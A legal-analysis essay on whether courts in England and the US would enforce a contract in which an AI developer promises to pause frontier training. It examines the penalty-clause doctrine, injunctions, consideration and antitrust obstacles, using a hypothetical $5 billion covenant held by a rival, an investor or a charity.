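# Would courts enforce a contract to pause frontier AI training? Penalty clauses, injunctions and specific performance in English and US law

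## What a pause covenant is and what a court can do when it is broken

A pause covenant is a contractual promise by an AI developer not to carry out specified frontier training for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met. Frontier training is the long computation, on many thousands of specialised chips, that produces the most capable AI models. A developer might make this promise to reassure a competitor, an investor or the public that it will give safety research time to catch up. It might also agree to pay a large sum if it breaks the promise.

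A pause covenant is a contract in which a developer promises one particular party, the holder, that it will pause frontier AI training. It binds only that developer, whereas a statute could bind all of them, and ordinarily only the holder can sue. The promise's value depends largely on what a court will do if the developer breaks it. English and American courts share a common-law tradition but now differ on some of the points that matter most here. No court in either country has ruled on a pause covenant, so any answer relies on analogies to other kinds of disputes.

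### What a court can do about a breach

A party breaches a contract when it fails to do what it promised or does what it promised not to do. Lawyers call a promise not to do something a negative covenant. A pause covenant is a negative covenant because the developer performs it by not training.

The ordinary remedy is damages, meaning compensation in money. Under Robinson v Harman (1848), English courts award enough to put the claimant where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract, and American courts use the same measure. The claimant has to prove its loss, and a claimant who lost nothing gets a token award of a pound or a dollar.

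To avoid arguments about proof, the parties can agree in advance on the amount payable on breach. Courts call the agreed sum liquidated damages if they will enforce it, and a penalty if they refuse to because it is excessive. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the holder's legitimate interest in performance, while American courts tend to compare it more directly with the loss.

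A court can also order specific performance, which requires a party to carry out a contractual promise, such as a promise to sell a house. Or it can grant an injunction, which requires a party to do or stop doing something and is the natural remedy for a negative covenant. A developer that broke an injunction by training would be in contempt of court. In England, the court can then fine the developer, seize its assets and imprison the individuals responsible for up to two years. An American judge can set a fine that grows daily until the company obeys.

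Courts nonetheless treat money as the normal remedy, partly for historical reasons. The old common law courts awarded money, while a separate English court, the Court of Chancery, gave orders, but only when money was inadequate. England merged the two systems in the 1870s and the American federal courts did the same in 1938, but the rule survived. Money is also more practical, because a money judgment ends the dispute, whereas a judge may have to supervise compliance with an order. An order can also give the claimant bargaining power worth far more than the performance itself.

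The remedy affects a developer's incentive to keep the covenant. Suppose a forbidden training run would bring in $8 billion more than it costs, and the holder could prove a loss of $1 billion. If damages are the only remedy, the developer can train, pay the $1 billion and keep $7 billion. Economists call this an efficient breach, and many regard it as harmless because the developer gains and the holder is no worse off. An enforceable agreed sum of $5 billion still leaves the developer $3 billion ahead. Under an injunction, the developer has to stop or buy the holder's consent at whatever price the holder will accept. A holder who wants the pause itself will therefore prefer an injunction to money, and value the agreed sum mainly as a deterrent.

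### The example covenant and its three holders

The discussion needs a concrete contract to test, and this one is hypothetical. Its terms are short:

- For 12 months from signature, the developer will start no training run above a stated compute threshold, that is, a stated total amount of computation.
- If it starts such a run, it will pay the holder $5 billion.
- The holder may also seek an injunction.

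Without the word "also", the developer could argue that the parties meant the $5 billion as the price of permission to train, and that the holder would have no further claim once it was paid.

The agreed sum of $5 billion is serious but not ruinous for a large developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, so the agreed sum equals some 27 days of revenue. Anthropic made a loss that quarter, so it would have to find the money from its reserves or its investors. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within 12 months. The agreed sum is about 7% of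 that one-year bill, much of which would presumably fall due whether or not the company was training.

Who holds the promise turns out to matter as much as the amount. There are three versions:

- A rival developer that gives the same promise in return. If the first developer resumes, the rival loses customers and ground in the race, which is a real financial loss though a hard one to calculate.
- An investor that paid for the promise, perhaps because it fears what an accident would do to the rest of its holdings. It can point to the price it paid. It would struggle to show what a breach cost it, since the new model might well make its shares in the developer more valuable.
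- A charity that works on AI safety. It would lose no money at all from a breach. Ordinary damages would give it a token award, so everything depends on the agreed sum and the injunction.

### Pause promises in 2026

Developers' best-known statements about pausing fall well short of the example covenant. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards that more capable models require, and dropped its commitment to halt training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. It was free to do so because the policy was its own statement and no outsider had bargained for it.

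Four months later Anthropic raised the subject again in a June essay on AI systems that design their own successors. In a passage quoted by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional prediction about its own conduct gives nobody a right to sue. Anthropic included the condition because it thought a lone pause would only change who was in front. Felstead agrees, and points to the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, which asked all laboratories to stop for six months. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory stopped.

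OpenAI has a longer-standing conditional promise. Its Charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, observes that the Charter has no settled test for when a project is close enough or safety-conscious enough to qualify.

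On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. The companies undertook to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these undertakings is a promise to pause. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the parties announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

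None of these statements has both a holder who can sue and a sum to pay on breach.

### Whether there is a contract at all

The president's phrase bears on the first requirement for enforcement, that the parties intend legal consequences. In Rose and Frank v Crompton (1925), the House of Lords, then the highest English court, declined to enforce a trading arrangement because the parties had described it as an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement. A pause covenant needs to state that the parties do intend to be legally bound, and the $5 billion clause would itself be good evidence of that intention.

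For a promise to bind, English and American law also require consideration, which means the holder must give something in exchange. The rival gives its own pause and the investor gives money, so both meet this requirement, but the charity may have given nothing.

English law offers a partial way round this. A developer can make its promise by deed, a formally signed and witnessed document that binds without consideration. The charity could then sue for the agreed sum. But injunctions and specific performance come from the Court of Chancery, where the rule was that equity will not assist a volunteer, meaning someone who gave nothing for the promise. A charity relying on a deed alone could therefore have a claim to $5 billion but no way to stop the training. It can avoid this problem by paying a nominal sum for the promise. In Mountford v Scott (1975), the Court of Appeal ordered a homeowner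 to sell under an option for which the buyer had paid £1.

An American charity should not rely on the same device. Most states have removed much of the legal effect of the private seal, the American counterpart of the deed, and the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, treats a purely nominal payment as a pretence of a bargain. The charity would do better to give something of substance in return for the promise, such as a safety evaluation or a year of auditing. Failing that, it could argue that it relied on the promise to its detriment. A court can enforce a promise on that ground but may limit the remedy to what justice requires, which could be far less than $5 billion.

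The terms must also be clear enough to apply. Judges try hard to find a meaning in commercial contracts, but in Scammell v Ouston (1941) the House of Lords refused to enforce a deal for a van "on hire-purchase terms" because nobody could say which terms. A compute threshold is much more precise, and the parties could borrow one from California's 2025 frontier AI statute. The statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adapt a finished model or improve its skills.

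A developer's lawyers could still find loopholes in the example covenant. It covers only runs that the developer "starts" during the 12 months, so a run that began the day before signature falls outside it. A company might split one large run into several that each stay under the threshold, or leave the work to a subsidiary or a cloud partner. It might also spend the year on reinforcement learning for an existing model and argue that this is not a training run. Careful drafting can close each of these gaps. It matters more for the injunction than for the sum, because a judge will hesitate to threaten a company with contempt if its engineers cannot tell from the order what they may run.

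According to Felstead, Anthropic said in its June essay that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The example covenant has a fixed start and end, so it doesn't need separate conditions for triggering or lifting the pause. It still needs an inspection right, because otherwise the holder may not learn of a forbidden training run until the developer releases the model.

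### Agreements between rivals and the Sherman Act

Even if a promise is clear, supported by consideration and seriously meant, a court will award neither the agreed sum nor an order to pause if the promise is unlawful. Illegality is the most serious threshold problem for a pause covenant, especially when a rival is the one trying to enforce it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would cover almost any contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output.

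Felstead argues that a formal pause agreement between laboratories is at real risk of falling into the per se category, since in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. However, his longer paper notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with. They have had no experience with pause agreements, so a judge might well choose the rule of reason instead.

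That would not settle matters in the developers' favour, because of National Society of Professional Engineers v United States (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that engineers competing on price would cut corners and do dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant may show that its agreement helps competition but may not argue that competition itself is dangerous, which the Court considered an argument for Congress. The argument for a pause is very close to the one the engineers lost. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different in kind, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference looks like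 one of degree, although it could be enormous.

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, including commitment, verification and consequences for defection, also prove an agreement between competitors. The $5 billion clause is one such consequence, so the better the parties draft it for a contract claim, the more useful it is to an antitrust plaintiff, who can ask for triple damages.

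A developer that wants to break its covenant could also argue that the covenant is illegal. In Kaiser Steel v Mullins (1982), a steel company had promised to pay into a union's benefit funds whenever it bought coal from producers outside the union's agreement. When the funds' trustees sued, the company pleaded that its own promise was illegal, and the US Supreme Court held that it was entitled to that defence. The defence failed in Kelly v Kosuga (1959), where a buyer of onions argued that the sale was part of a scheme to keep onions off the market. The Court made the buyer pay because paying a fair price for onions is lawful in itself. A rival suing on the example covenant looks much more like the trustees than the onion seller, because it would be asking the court to enforce the restraint itself.

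#### Separate contracts with a shared auditor

One response is to keep the rivals from contracting with each other. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it, other developers learn of the failure, and all of them stop work on similar models. They investigate, add precautions and resume once the models meet set safety thresholds.

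Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of four versions of the scheme. If developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. If they sign a pausing agreement with each other, the risk is considerable. If a law requires them to pause, obeying it breaks no antitrust rule. In the remaining version, each developer signs its own contract with a mutual auditor, an outside body that tests all the frontier models, and promises to pause when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed.

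Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct pact, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave the auditor no discretion. He does not think it safe, because one firm's failed test still cuts another firm's output. Interstate Circuit v United States (1939) supports his caution. A cinema chain asked eight film distributors, in a letter that named them all, to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas, and they complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had ever agreed with one another, because each knew of the joint plan and took part.

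The safety charity could easily end up in the auditor's position. If it holds a covenant from only one developer, no competing developer is a party, and a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. If it collects matching covenants from five developers, each conditional on the other four, its position starts to resemble the cinema chain's. Dropping the conditions would lower the legal risk, but few developers are likely to sign without them. The investor faces a milder form of this risk if it also owns a large stake in a competing laboratory.

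#### The subscribers' suit

A court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

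The alleged agreement consists mostly of public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also rely on a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. These statements may not amount to an agreement, since companies that merely watch and follow one another do not break section 1. A signed pause covenant between two of the defendants would clearly be an agreement.

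According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. On that view, a covenant that a single developer gives to an investor or a charity is much less objectionable than one between rivals, although it is still a contract to which section 1 applies.

An antitrust exemption would solve the rivals' problem, but it does not look close. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, which is much less than permission to sign a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that he would not agree to an exemption under any circumstances. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, but a halt to training is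 the hardest form of that work to defend.

California, where several of the developers have their headquarters, also has a statute that voids contracts restraining anyone from a lawful business. But the state's Supreme Court held in Ixchel Pharma v Biogen (2020) that restraints between businesses are subject to a rule of reason and are not automatically void. In that case, a drug company had agreed in a settlement to stop developing a certain kind of treatment. The precedent helps the investor and the charity, because it means that a promise to stop developing a product can be lawful in California if the reasons for it are good enough.

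### Restraint of trade and competition in English law

If the parties chose English law for the contract, two English rules would apply in addition to the Sherman Act, which covers restraints on American commerce whatever law the contract names.

The older one is the doctrine of restraint of trade. Since Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt (1894), a restraint has been void unless it is reasonable in the interests of the parties and of the public. In that case, the House of Lords upheld a promise by an arms manufacturer who had sold his business not to compete anywhere in the world for 25 years, because the buyer had paid for the goodwill and was entitled to protect it. A 12-month pause in large training runs is modest by comparison, and the developer can go on selling its existing models.

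The covenant must also protect an interest other than freedom from competition. In Vancouver Malt and Sake Brewing v Vancouver Breweries (1934), a company that was licensed to brew beer but brewed only sake took $15,000 for a promise to make no beer for 15 years. The Privy Council, hearing the case on appeal from Canada, held the promise void. The company had no beer business to sell, so the buyer had paid only for freedom from competition. A rival that holds a pause covenant would have to show that it wanted something more. Its own matching pause would help, as would evidence that both companies feared what they might build. The charity has an easier case because it does not compete with anyone.

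The UK Supreme Court narrowed the restraint of trade doctrine in Peninsula Securities v Dunnes Stores (2020), holding that it does not apply to types of covenant long accepted as normal in commercial life. Pause covenants are too new to have gained that acceptance, so the doctrine can still apply to them.

The second rule comes from the Competition Act 1998, which prohibits and makes void agreements between businesses that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the United Kingdom. The Act's examples include agreements that limit or control technical development, which almost exactly describes a pause between rivals. The Act exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, so long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and competition remains. Rivals could argue that safer models count as progress,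 but they would have to prove it. They would also struggle to show that consumers get a fair share, because most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people who are not customers.

In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, accepted that it would count the benefits of climate change agreements to the whole British public, not only to buyers of the product. This is a partial precedent because the guidance covers only the environment, but the regulator could fairly easily extend the same reasoning to AI safety.

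The Act may not apply to a charity at all. The prohibition covers agreements between "undertakings", which means bodies engaged in economic activity. A charity that merely holds one developer's promise is probably not an undertaking, though it probably would be if it sold auditing services to the developers.

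## How English courts judge an agreed sum: Cavendish v Makdessi and ParkingEye v Beavis

If the covenant is a valid contract and is not void under competition law, the holder can claim the $5 billion as soon as the developer starts a forbidden run. The developer will argue that the sum is a penalty. An English court will then either enforce the sum in full or, if it agrees with the developer, refuse to enforce it at all, because it does not reduce a penalty to a fair amount. If it refuses, the holder can claim only ordinary damages.

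The penalty rule goes back to sixteenth-century bonds, in which one party promised to pay a large fixed sum unless it performed some other obligation. The Court of Chancery treated the sum as security and stopped the holder of the bond from collecting more than its actual loss, plus interest and costs. The common law courts later adopted the rule and turned it into the present refusal to enforce penalties.

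### Dunlop and the genuine pre-estimate of loss

For a century, judges relied on Lord Dunedin's speech in *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co., Ltd. v. New Garage and Motor, Ltd* (1915). Dunlop had supplied a garage with tyres at a discount. In return the garage promised, among other things, not to resell them to private customers below Dunlop's list price, and to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube it sold or offered in breach. The garage sold below the list price. The Court of Appeal considered the £5 a penalty and awarded Dunlop £2 in nominal damages, but the House of Lords enforced the clause.

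Lord Dunedin contrasted a genuine pre-estimate of damage, which a court will enforce, with a sum meant to frighten the other side into performing, which it will not. He offered four tests to tell them apart:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach.
- It is a penalty if the breach consists only of failing to pay money and the agreed sum is larger than the debt.
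- There is a presumption, but no more, that it is a penalty if the same lump sum is payable for several events, some serious and some trifling.
- A sum can be a genuine pre-estimate even though the loss is almost impossible to estimate precisely.

The rival could draw some support from the fourth test, because everyone would expect it to lose business but nobody could say how much. The charity would fail the first test because it has no conceivable loss.

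Lord Dunedin offered his tests as considerations that might help, but later judges treated them almost as a statute. The tests fitted badly outside simple damages clauses. In Lordsvale v Bank of Zambia (1996), for example, a lender charged an extra 1% interest while the borrower was in default. The extra interest was not an estimate of loss, but the judge upheld it because a borrower in default is a worse credit risk and lenders ordinarily charge more for worse risks.

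The Supreme Court reconsidered the law on penalty clauses in 2015, in two appeals heard together. Lords Neuberger and Sumption (2015), in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*, pointed out that even the clause in Dunlop had failed all but the last of Lord Dunedin's tests. The £5 covered breaches of very different seriousness and had no relation to the loss on any one tyre. They thought another judge in that case, Lord Atkinson, had given the real explanation, that Dunlop was protecting its whole distribution system from price-cutting. (Fixing resale prices in this way would now be unlawful.) They also rejected the contrast between an estimate and a deterrent, because a clause may be both or neither, and a deterrent is just one way of influencing the other party's conduct.

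Cavendish's lawyers asked the court to abolish the penalty rule. Lords Neuberger and Sumption doubted that judges would invent it today, but they kept it, partly because almost every major Western legal system has a similar rule.

### The advertising business and the car park

The first appeal concerned the largest advertising and marketing group in the Middle East. In February 2008 its founder, Talal El Makdessi, and his co-owner, Joseph Ghossoub, agreed to sell 47.4% of it to Cavendish, a company in the WPP advertising group. The sale brought WPP's holding to 60%. The price was up to $147.5 million in four payments. The sellers would keep the first two, worth $65.5 million, and the other two depended on profits up to 2011. The group had net assets of $69.7 million, but the maximum price implied a value of more than $300 million. Cavendish was therefore paying mainly for goodwill, which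 depended heavily on the two men's personal relationships with clients and senior staff.

To protect it, the sellers promised not to compete with the group or to poach its clients and senior employees. Two clauses dealt with a seller who broke that promise:

- Under clause 5.1 he lost the two later payments, which in Makdessi's case could have been worth about $44.2 million.
- Under clause 5.6 Cavendish could make him sell his remaining shares for their share of the net assets, with nothing for goodwill. Had he kept his promise, he could have required Cavendish to buy those shares at a price based on profits, up to $75 million.

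Makdessi went on helping a competitor called Carat, without pay, and eventually admitted it. He paid $500,000 to settle the group's own claim against him as a director, and Cavendish accepted that it had no separate loss it could recover. His lawyers argued that the two clauses bore no relation to loss. They said a trivial breach that left profits intact would cost him more than a serious one that destroyed them, because the payments he forfeited rose with profits. The Court of Appeal held that both clauses were penalties, but all seven Supreme Court justices disagreed and enforced them.

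Neuberger and Sumption reasoned that Cavendish had an interest to protect beyond its right to compensation. It had bought a business whose value depended on the sellers' loyalty, and any disloyalty by a seller made the business worth less to it. They said the size of that reduction was a matter "for negotiation, not forensic assessment". The parties had negotiated for six months with leading law firms on both sides, and the judges saw no basis for replacing the agreed figure.

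The second appeal concerned an £85 parking charge. On 15 April 2013 a motorist named Beavis left his car for two hours and 56 minutes at a retail park in Chelmsford, where parking was free for up to two hours. About 20 large signs warned of the £85 charge for breaking the rules. ParkingEye managed the car park for the pension fund that owned it, paid the fund about £1,000 a week for the right to do so, and got its income from the charges. It gained £85 and lost nothing when a motorist overstayed, and both sides agreed that the main purpose of the charge was to deter overstaying.

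The court upheld the charge by six to one. The retail park needed spaces to turn over so that customers could park, and ParkingEye needed an income from running the scheme. Ordinary damages protected neither interest, because there was no loss to compensate. Lord Toulson dissented because he thought the charge unfair under the consumer contract regulations, which do not apply to a covenant an AI company gives in the course of its business.

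ParkingEye matters more than Cavendish for the charity. Makdessi lost money he had hoped to receive and shares he would still be paid something for, whereas Beavis had to pay a fixed sum to a company his breach had not harmed. A charity suing for $5 billion would be asking for the same kind of order, but for about 45 million times as much.

### Breach and secondary obligations

The penalty rule applies only to obligations that arise from a breach of contract. English judges do not otherwise review whether a bargain is fair, so a party that has agreed to pay too much must still pay. Lawyers call what a party promised to do a primary obligation and what it must do because it broke that promise a secondary obligation, and only a secondary obligation can be a penalty.

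Whether the penalty rule applies can depend on the contract's wording. If the developer made no promise to pause but agreed to pay $5 billion in the event that it trained, the payment would be a conditional primary obligation and the rule would not apply, provided a judge accepted that this was the substance of the deal and not a disguise. In the example covenant, the developer does promise to pause, so the $5 billion is a secondary obligation and the rule applies.

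Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption, with whom Lord Carnwath agreed, thought that both clauses in Cavendish were primary obligations. They saw clause 5.1 as a price adjustment, because the sellers earned the full price partly by transferring their shares and partly by staying loyal. The other four justices did not adopt their reasoning for both clauses. Lord Hodge saw a strong argument for this reasoning on clause 5.1 but treated clause 5.6 as secondary, since parties could otherwise avoid the rule too easily, and Lord Clarke took the same view. Lord Mance asked whether the clauses were extravagant and upheld both, and Lord Toulson agreed with him and with Lord Hodge. A holder that presented the $5 billion as a kind of price would therefore be relying on the reasoning of three judges out of seven, and its covenant has no price for the sum to adjust. The holder would do better to accept that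 the rule applies and argue the two remaining points, interest and proportion.

### Interest and proportion

Under Neuberger and Sumption's test, a clause is a penalty if it is a secondary obligation that imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in having the promise kept. That party has a legitimate interest in performance or a suitable alternative to it, but not in punishment.

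Lord Mance asked whether the clause protects a "legitimate business interest" and, if so, whether it is extravagant, exorbitant or unconscionable. Lord Hodge asked whether the sum is exorbitant or unconscionable given the innocent party's interest in performance, which he said might be "commercial or otherwise". The two tests usually give the same answer. But the charity has no business, so it would rely on Lord Hodge's wording and the developer on Lord Mance's.

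Lord Hodge's approach to clauses that fix the damages for a breach is less helpful to the charity, because he would still compare the sum with the highest damages that could possibly arise. Neuberger and Sumption likewise expected that in a straightforward damages clause the holder's interest would rarely go beyond compensation, so Lord Dunedin's tests would usually be good enough. If a judge read the $5 billion as an estimate of the charity's loss, the clause would almost certainly fail. Lord Hodge upheld the £85 because ParkingEye had never presented it as compensation. The charity's covenant should likewise state that the sum exists to secure the pause. Many lawyers would label it "liquidated damages" out of habit, and although the label would not decide the case, it would encourage the judge to compare the sum with the charity's loss.

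Judges assess whether the agreed sum was proportionate when the contract was made, so it does not matter whether the forbidden training run turns out to be harmless. They look at what the contract records and at what both parties knew or could reasonably have known. The party that wants the pause should therefore write any unusual reason for it into the contract.

The developer has to prove that the sum is excessive, which is harder if the contract was properly negotiated. Lords Neuberger and Sumption held that where properly advised parties of comparable bargaining power have negotiated a contract, there is a "strong initial presumption" that they are the best judges of what is legitimate. Lord Mance said more cautiously that legal advice and arm's-length negotiation must at least be relevant. Lord Hodge refused to exempt commercial contracts from the penalty rule, because judges would then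 have to inquire into bargaining power and the quality of each side's lawyers.

A frontier developer has excellent lawyers and is hard to force into a contract, so the presumption should apply in full to a covenant with a rival or a large investor. The charity has much less bargaining power than the developer, but the judges were worried about strong parties imposing harsh clauses on weak ones. Here the developer, the stronger party, would be challenging a clause it had agreed to.

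Lord Hodge added that Scottish judges are slower to help someone who deliberately does what he promised not to do than someone who fails to complete a task. He counted it against Makdessi that a seller could readily comply with a prohibition. The same reasoning suits a pause covenant, because a builder may finish late through bad weather, but a company that starts a computation on many thousands of chips does so deliberately.

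### Sums that judges have struck down since 2015

The 2015 test favours enforcement, but courts can still find a clause to be a penalty. In Vivienne Westwood v Conduit Street (2017), the fashion company rented a London shop under a lease with a side letter that reduced the rent. For the second five years, the letter capped the rent at £125,000 a year, while a rent review put the market rent at £232,500. If the tenant broke any term of the lease, the landlord could end the concession and claim the full rent from the start of the lease. The landlord did this after the tenant paid one instalment late. The High Court held that the clause was a penalty. The landlord had a real interest in prompt payment, but the tenant would have faced the same large bill for a minor breach as for a serious one, covering years in which it had done nothing wrong.

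The High Court has also refused to enforce a default interest clause. Tan's commentary for lenders reports that, in Ahuja v Victorygame, the court called a 400% increase in the rate "obviously extravagant" but suggested that, as a rule of thumb, an increase of up to 200% would be acceptable.

That rule of thumb seems less reliable after Houssein v London Credit, the leading recent case. A company owned by a married couple, the Housseins, took a one-year bridging loan of about £1.88 million at 1% a month. On default, the rate rose to 4% a month, compounded, or about 60% a year. The lender claimed the higher rate, alleging that the borrowers had broken a term against living in the mortgaged property.

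In June 2023 Richard Farnhill, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, held that the 4% rate was a penalty. According to JD Supra's *A penalty for your thoughts*, he found that the ordinary rate already reflected the borrowers' credit risk, that a typical default rate was 3%, and that the lender had applied the same rate to every kind of breach. The Court of Appeal held in June 2024 that he had used the wrong test. According to Building Law Monthly's *The Scope of the Penalty Clause Rule*, the court confirmed that a judge must ask, in three stages, whether the clause is a secondary obligation, what legitimate interest it protects, and whether the sum is extortionate, exorbitant or unconscionable. The court sent the case back, and in *Nuray Houssein & Ors v London Credit Limited & Anor*, Farnhill (2025) held in October that the same clause was not a penalty.

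This time the judge identified five legitimate interests and examined each relevant default separately. Hill Dickinson's *Default interest rate remains in lender's legitimate interests* (2026) describes the lender's exposure. Repayment depended on a precarious refinancing, and the lender was not authorised to lend against a borrower's own home. Doing so without authorisation is an offence that can bring an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison. On 1 July 2026 the Court of Appeal dismissed the borrowers' second appeal, even though the default rate was above the market rate.

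The case helps the holder of a pause covenant because it confirms that a sum can be higher than usual without being a penalty, and that breaking a promise about conduct, such as not living in a house, can carry a heavy financial consequence. It also shows how much depends on the trial judge, who decided the same clause both ways within 28 months. The Court of Appeal let his second decision stand because the evidence rationally supported it. Whoever loses at trial on whether the $5 billion is proportionate will probably find an appeal difficult unless the judge has misstated the law.

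### The rival and the investor

The rival has the most conventional claim, because it would lose customers if the contract were breached. Like Dunlop, it would struggle to trace any particular loss to the breach, and that difficulty is a reason to enforce an agreed sum.

The $5 billion sum looks defensible for a rival of Anthropic's size. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, and $5 billion is a little over 7% of that. A frontier company could plausibly lose that share to a competitor that secretly trained a better model while it paused. The lost profit might be smaller than the lost revenue, but the loss could also last longer than a year. A laboratory with annual revenue of $500 million would have more trouble justifying the sum, which would equal ten years of its sales. It would have to show a realistic prospect of growing into the market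 the developer took.

The rival would find it harder to show that its interest is "legitimate" than to justify the amount. Dunlop won by relying on an interest in fixed resale prices that no court would now protect, and a court would not protect a rival's interest in reducing competition either. Evidence that would answer a restraint of trade argument, such as the rival's own matching pause, would also help show that its interest is legitimate.

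An investor that bought the promise to protect its other holdings has a financial interest, which satisfies even Lord Mance's wording. Suppose a fund has $500 billion invested across the economy, so that a 1% fall caused by a serious AI accident would cost it $5 billion. It pays the developer $250 million for the covenant, and the agreed sum is $5 billion. A court should compare that sum with the interest the fund was protecting, although the developer would stress that it is 20 times the price. Cavendish supports the fund because the judges accepted that a buyer may attach a high value to a risk that no accountant could measure.

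The argument is weaker for a venture investor whose main asset is its stake in the developer. If the breach raises the value of its shares and it also collects $5 billion, it will struggle to explain what interest the payment was protecting. It would need a recital in the contract describing its concern, and evidence that the concern was genuine.

### Whether public safety can be a charity's own interest

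The charity wants the pause because it believes that frontier training endangers the public. A judge has to decide whether preventing that danger is a legitimate interest and, if so, whether it is the charity's own interest.

There is good authority that an interest need not be financial. In Clydebank Engineering v Castaneda (1904), the Spanish government had ordered torpedo boats from a Scottish shipyard, which agreed to pay £500 for each week of delay. The shipyard delivered late and argued that the delay had caused Spain no financial loss, because warships earn nothing. It added that boats delivered on time would have been sunk with the rest of the fleet in the war with the United States. The House of Lords enforced the charge. Lord Robertson thought it obvious that Spain had a deep interest in having its ships, and the judges considered it preposterous to hear naval experts argue over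 how the delay had affected the war.

But Spain was protecting its own navy. The developer will say that public safety is everyone's interest, that governments are responsible for it, and that a private body can't appoint itself to collect fines on the public's behalf. The Consumers' Association argued similarly in ParkingEye that only the contracting party's interest should count. Neuberger and Sumption rejected this. They took account of the landowner, the shops, the shoppers and "the public at large", because ParkingEye managed the car park for their benefit. They also held that the character of the charge could not depend on whether the owner ran the scheme itself or hired a contractor.

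This partly supports the charity's case. But ParkingEye had a contract with the landowner, and the charity has no such contract with the public. The judges also said that ParkingEye's own interest in running its business would have been enough, so they did not need the wider point to decide the case. A cautious judge could limit that point to agents and contractors.

The charity has a better argument in its own constitution. English law recognises an organisation as a charity only if its purposes are for the public benefit, and its trustees have a legal duty to pursue them. On this view, a charity whose purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophic AI accidents is pursuing its own interest when it bargains for a pause, just as a retailer is when it protects its sales, so it doesn't need to rely on the public's interest. The logic of the 2015 test also supports the charity, because an interest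 that ordinary damages can't protect justifies a larger agreed sum. An English judge would probably accept that the charity has a legitimate interest, although no reported penalty case has gone quite that far.

The interest must be in the pause, though, not in the money. Internal emails showing that the trustees hoped for a breach so that they could spend the $5 billion would be embarrassing but should not decide the case, because judges infer the purpose of a clause from the contract and its background, not from what the parties privately intended.

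#### Proportion to a catastrophe

Once a judge accepts that the charity may protect the public from catastrophe, it is hard to see how any sum could be out of proportion. If the judge values each life at $1 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A forbidden training run that raised the chance of that outcome by one in a million would cause an expected loss of $8 billion, which is more than the agreed sum. If the increase were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be $800 billion.

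The charity should be wary of this argument, because if it succeeded, the penalty rule would not apply to anyone who could describe a large enough disaster. On the second figure, a clause for $500 billion would also pass. Neuberger and Sumption said expressly that ParkingEye could not charge overstaying motorists whatever it liked. A judge is also unlikely to make a finding about whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten thousand, when experts disagree by far more than that.

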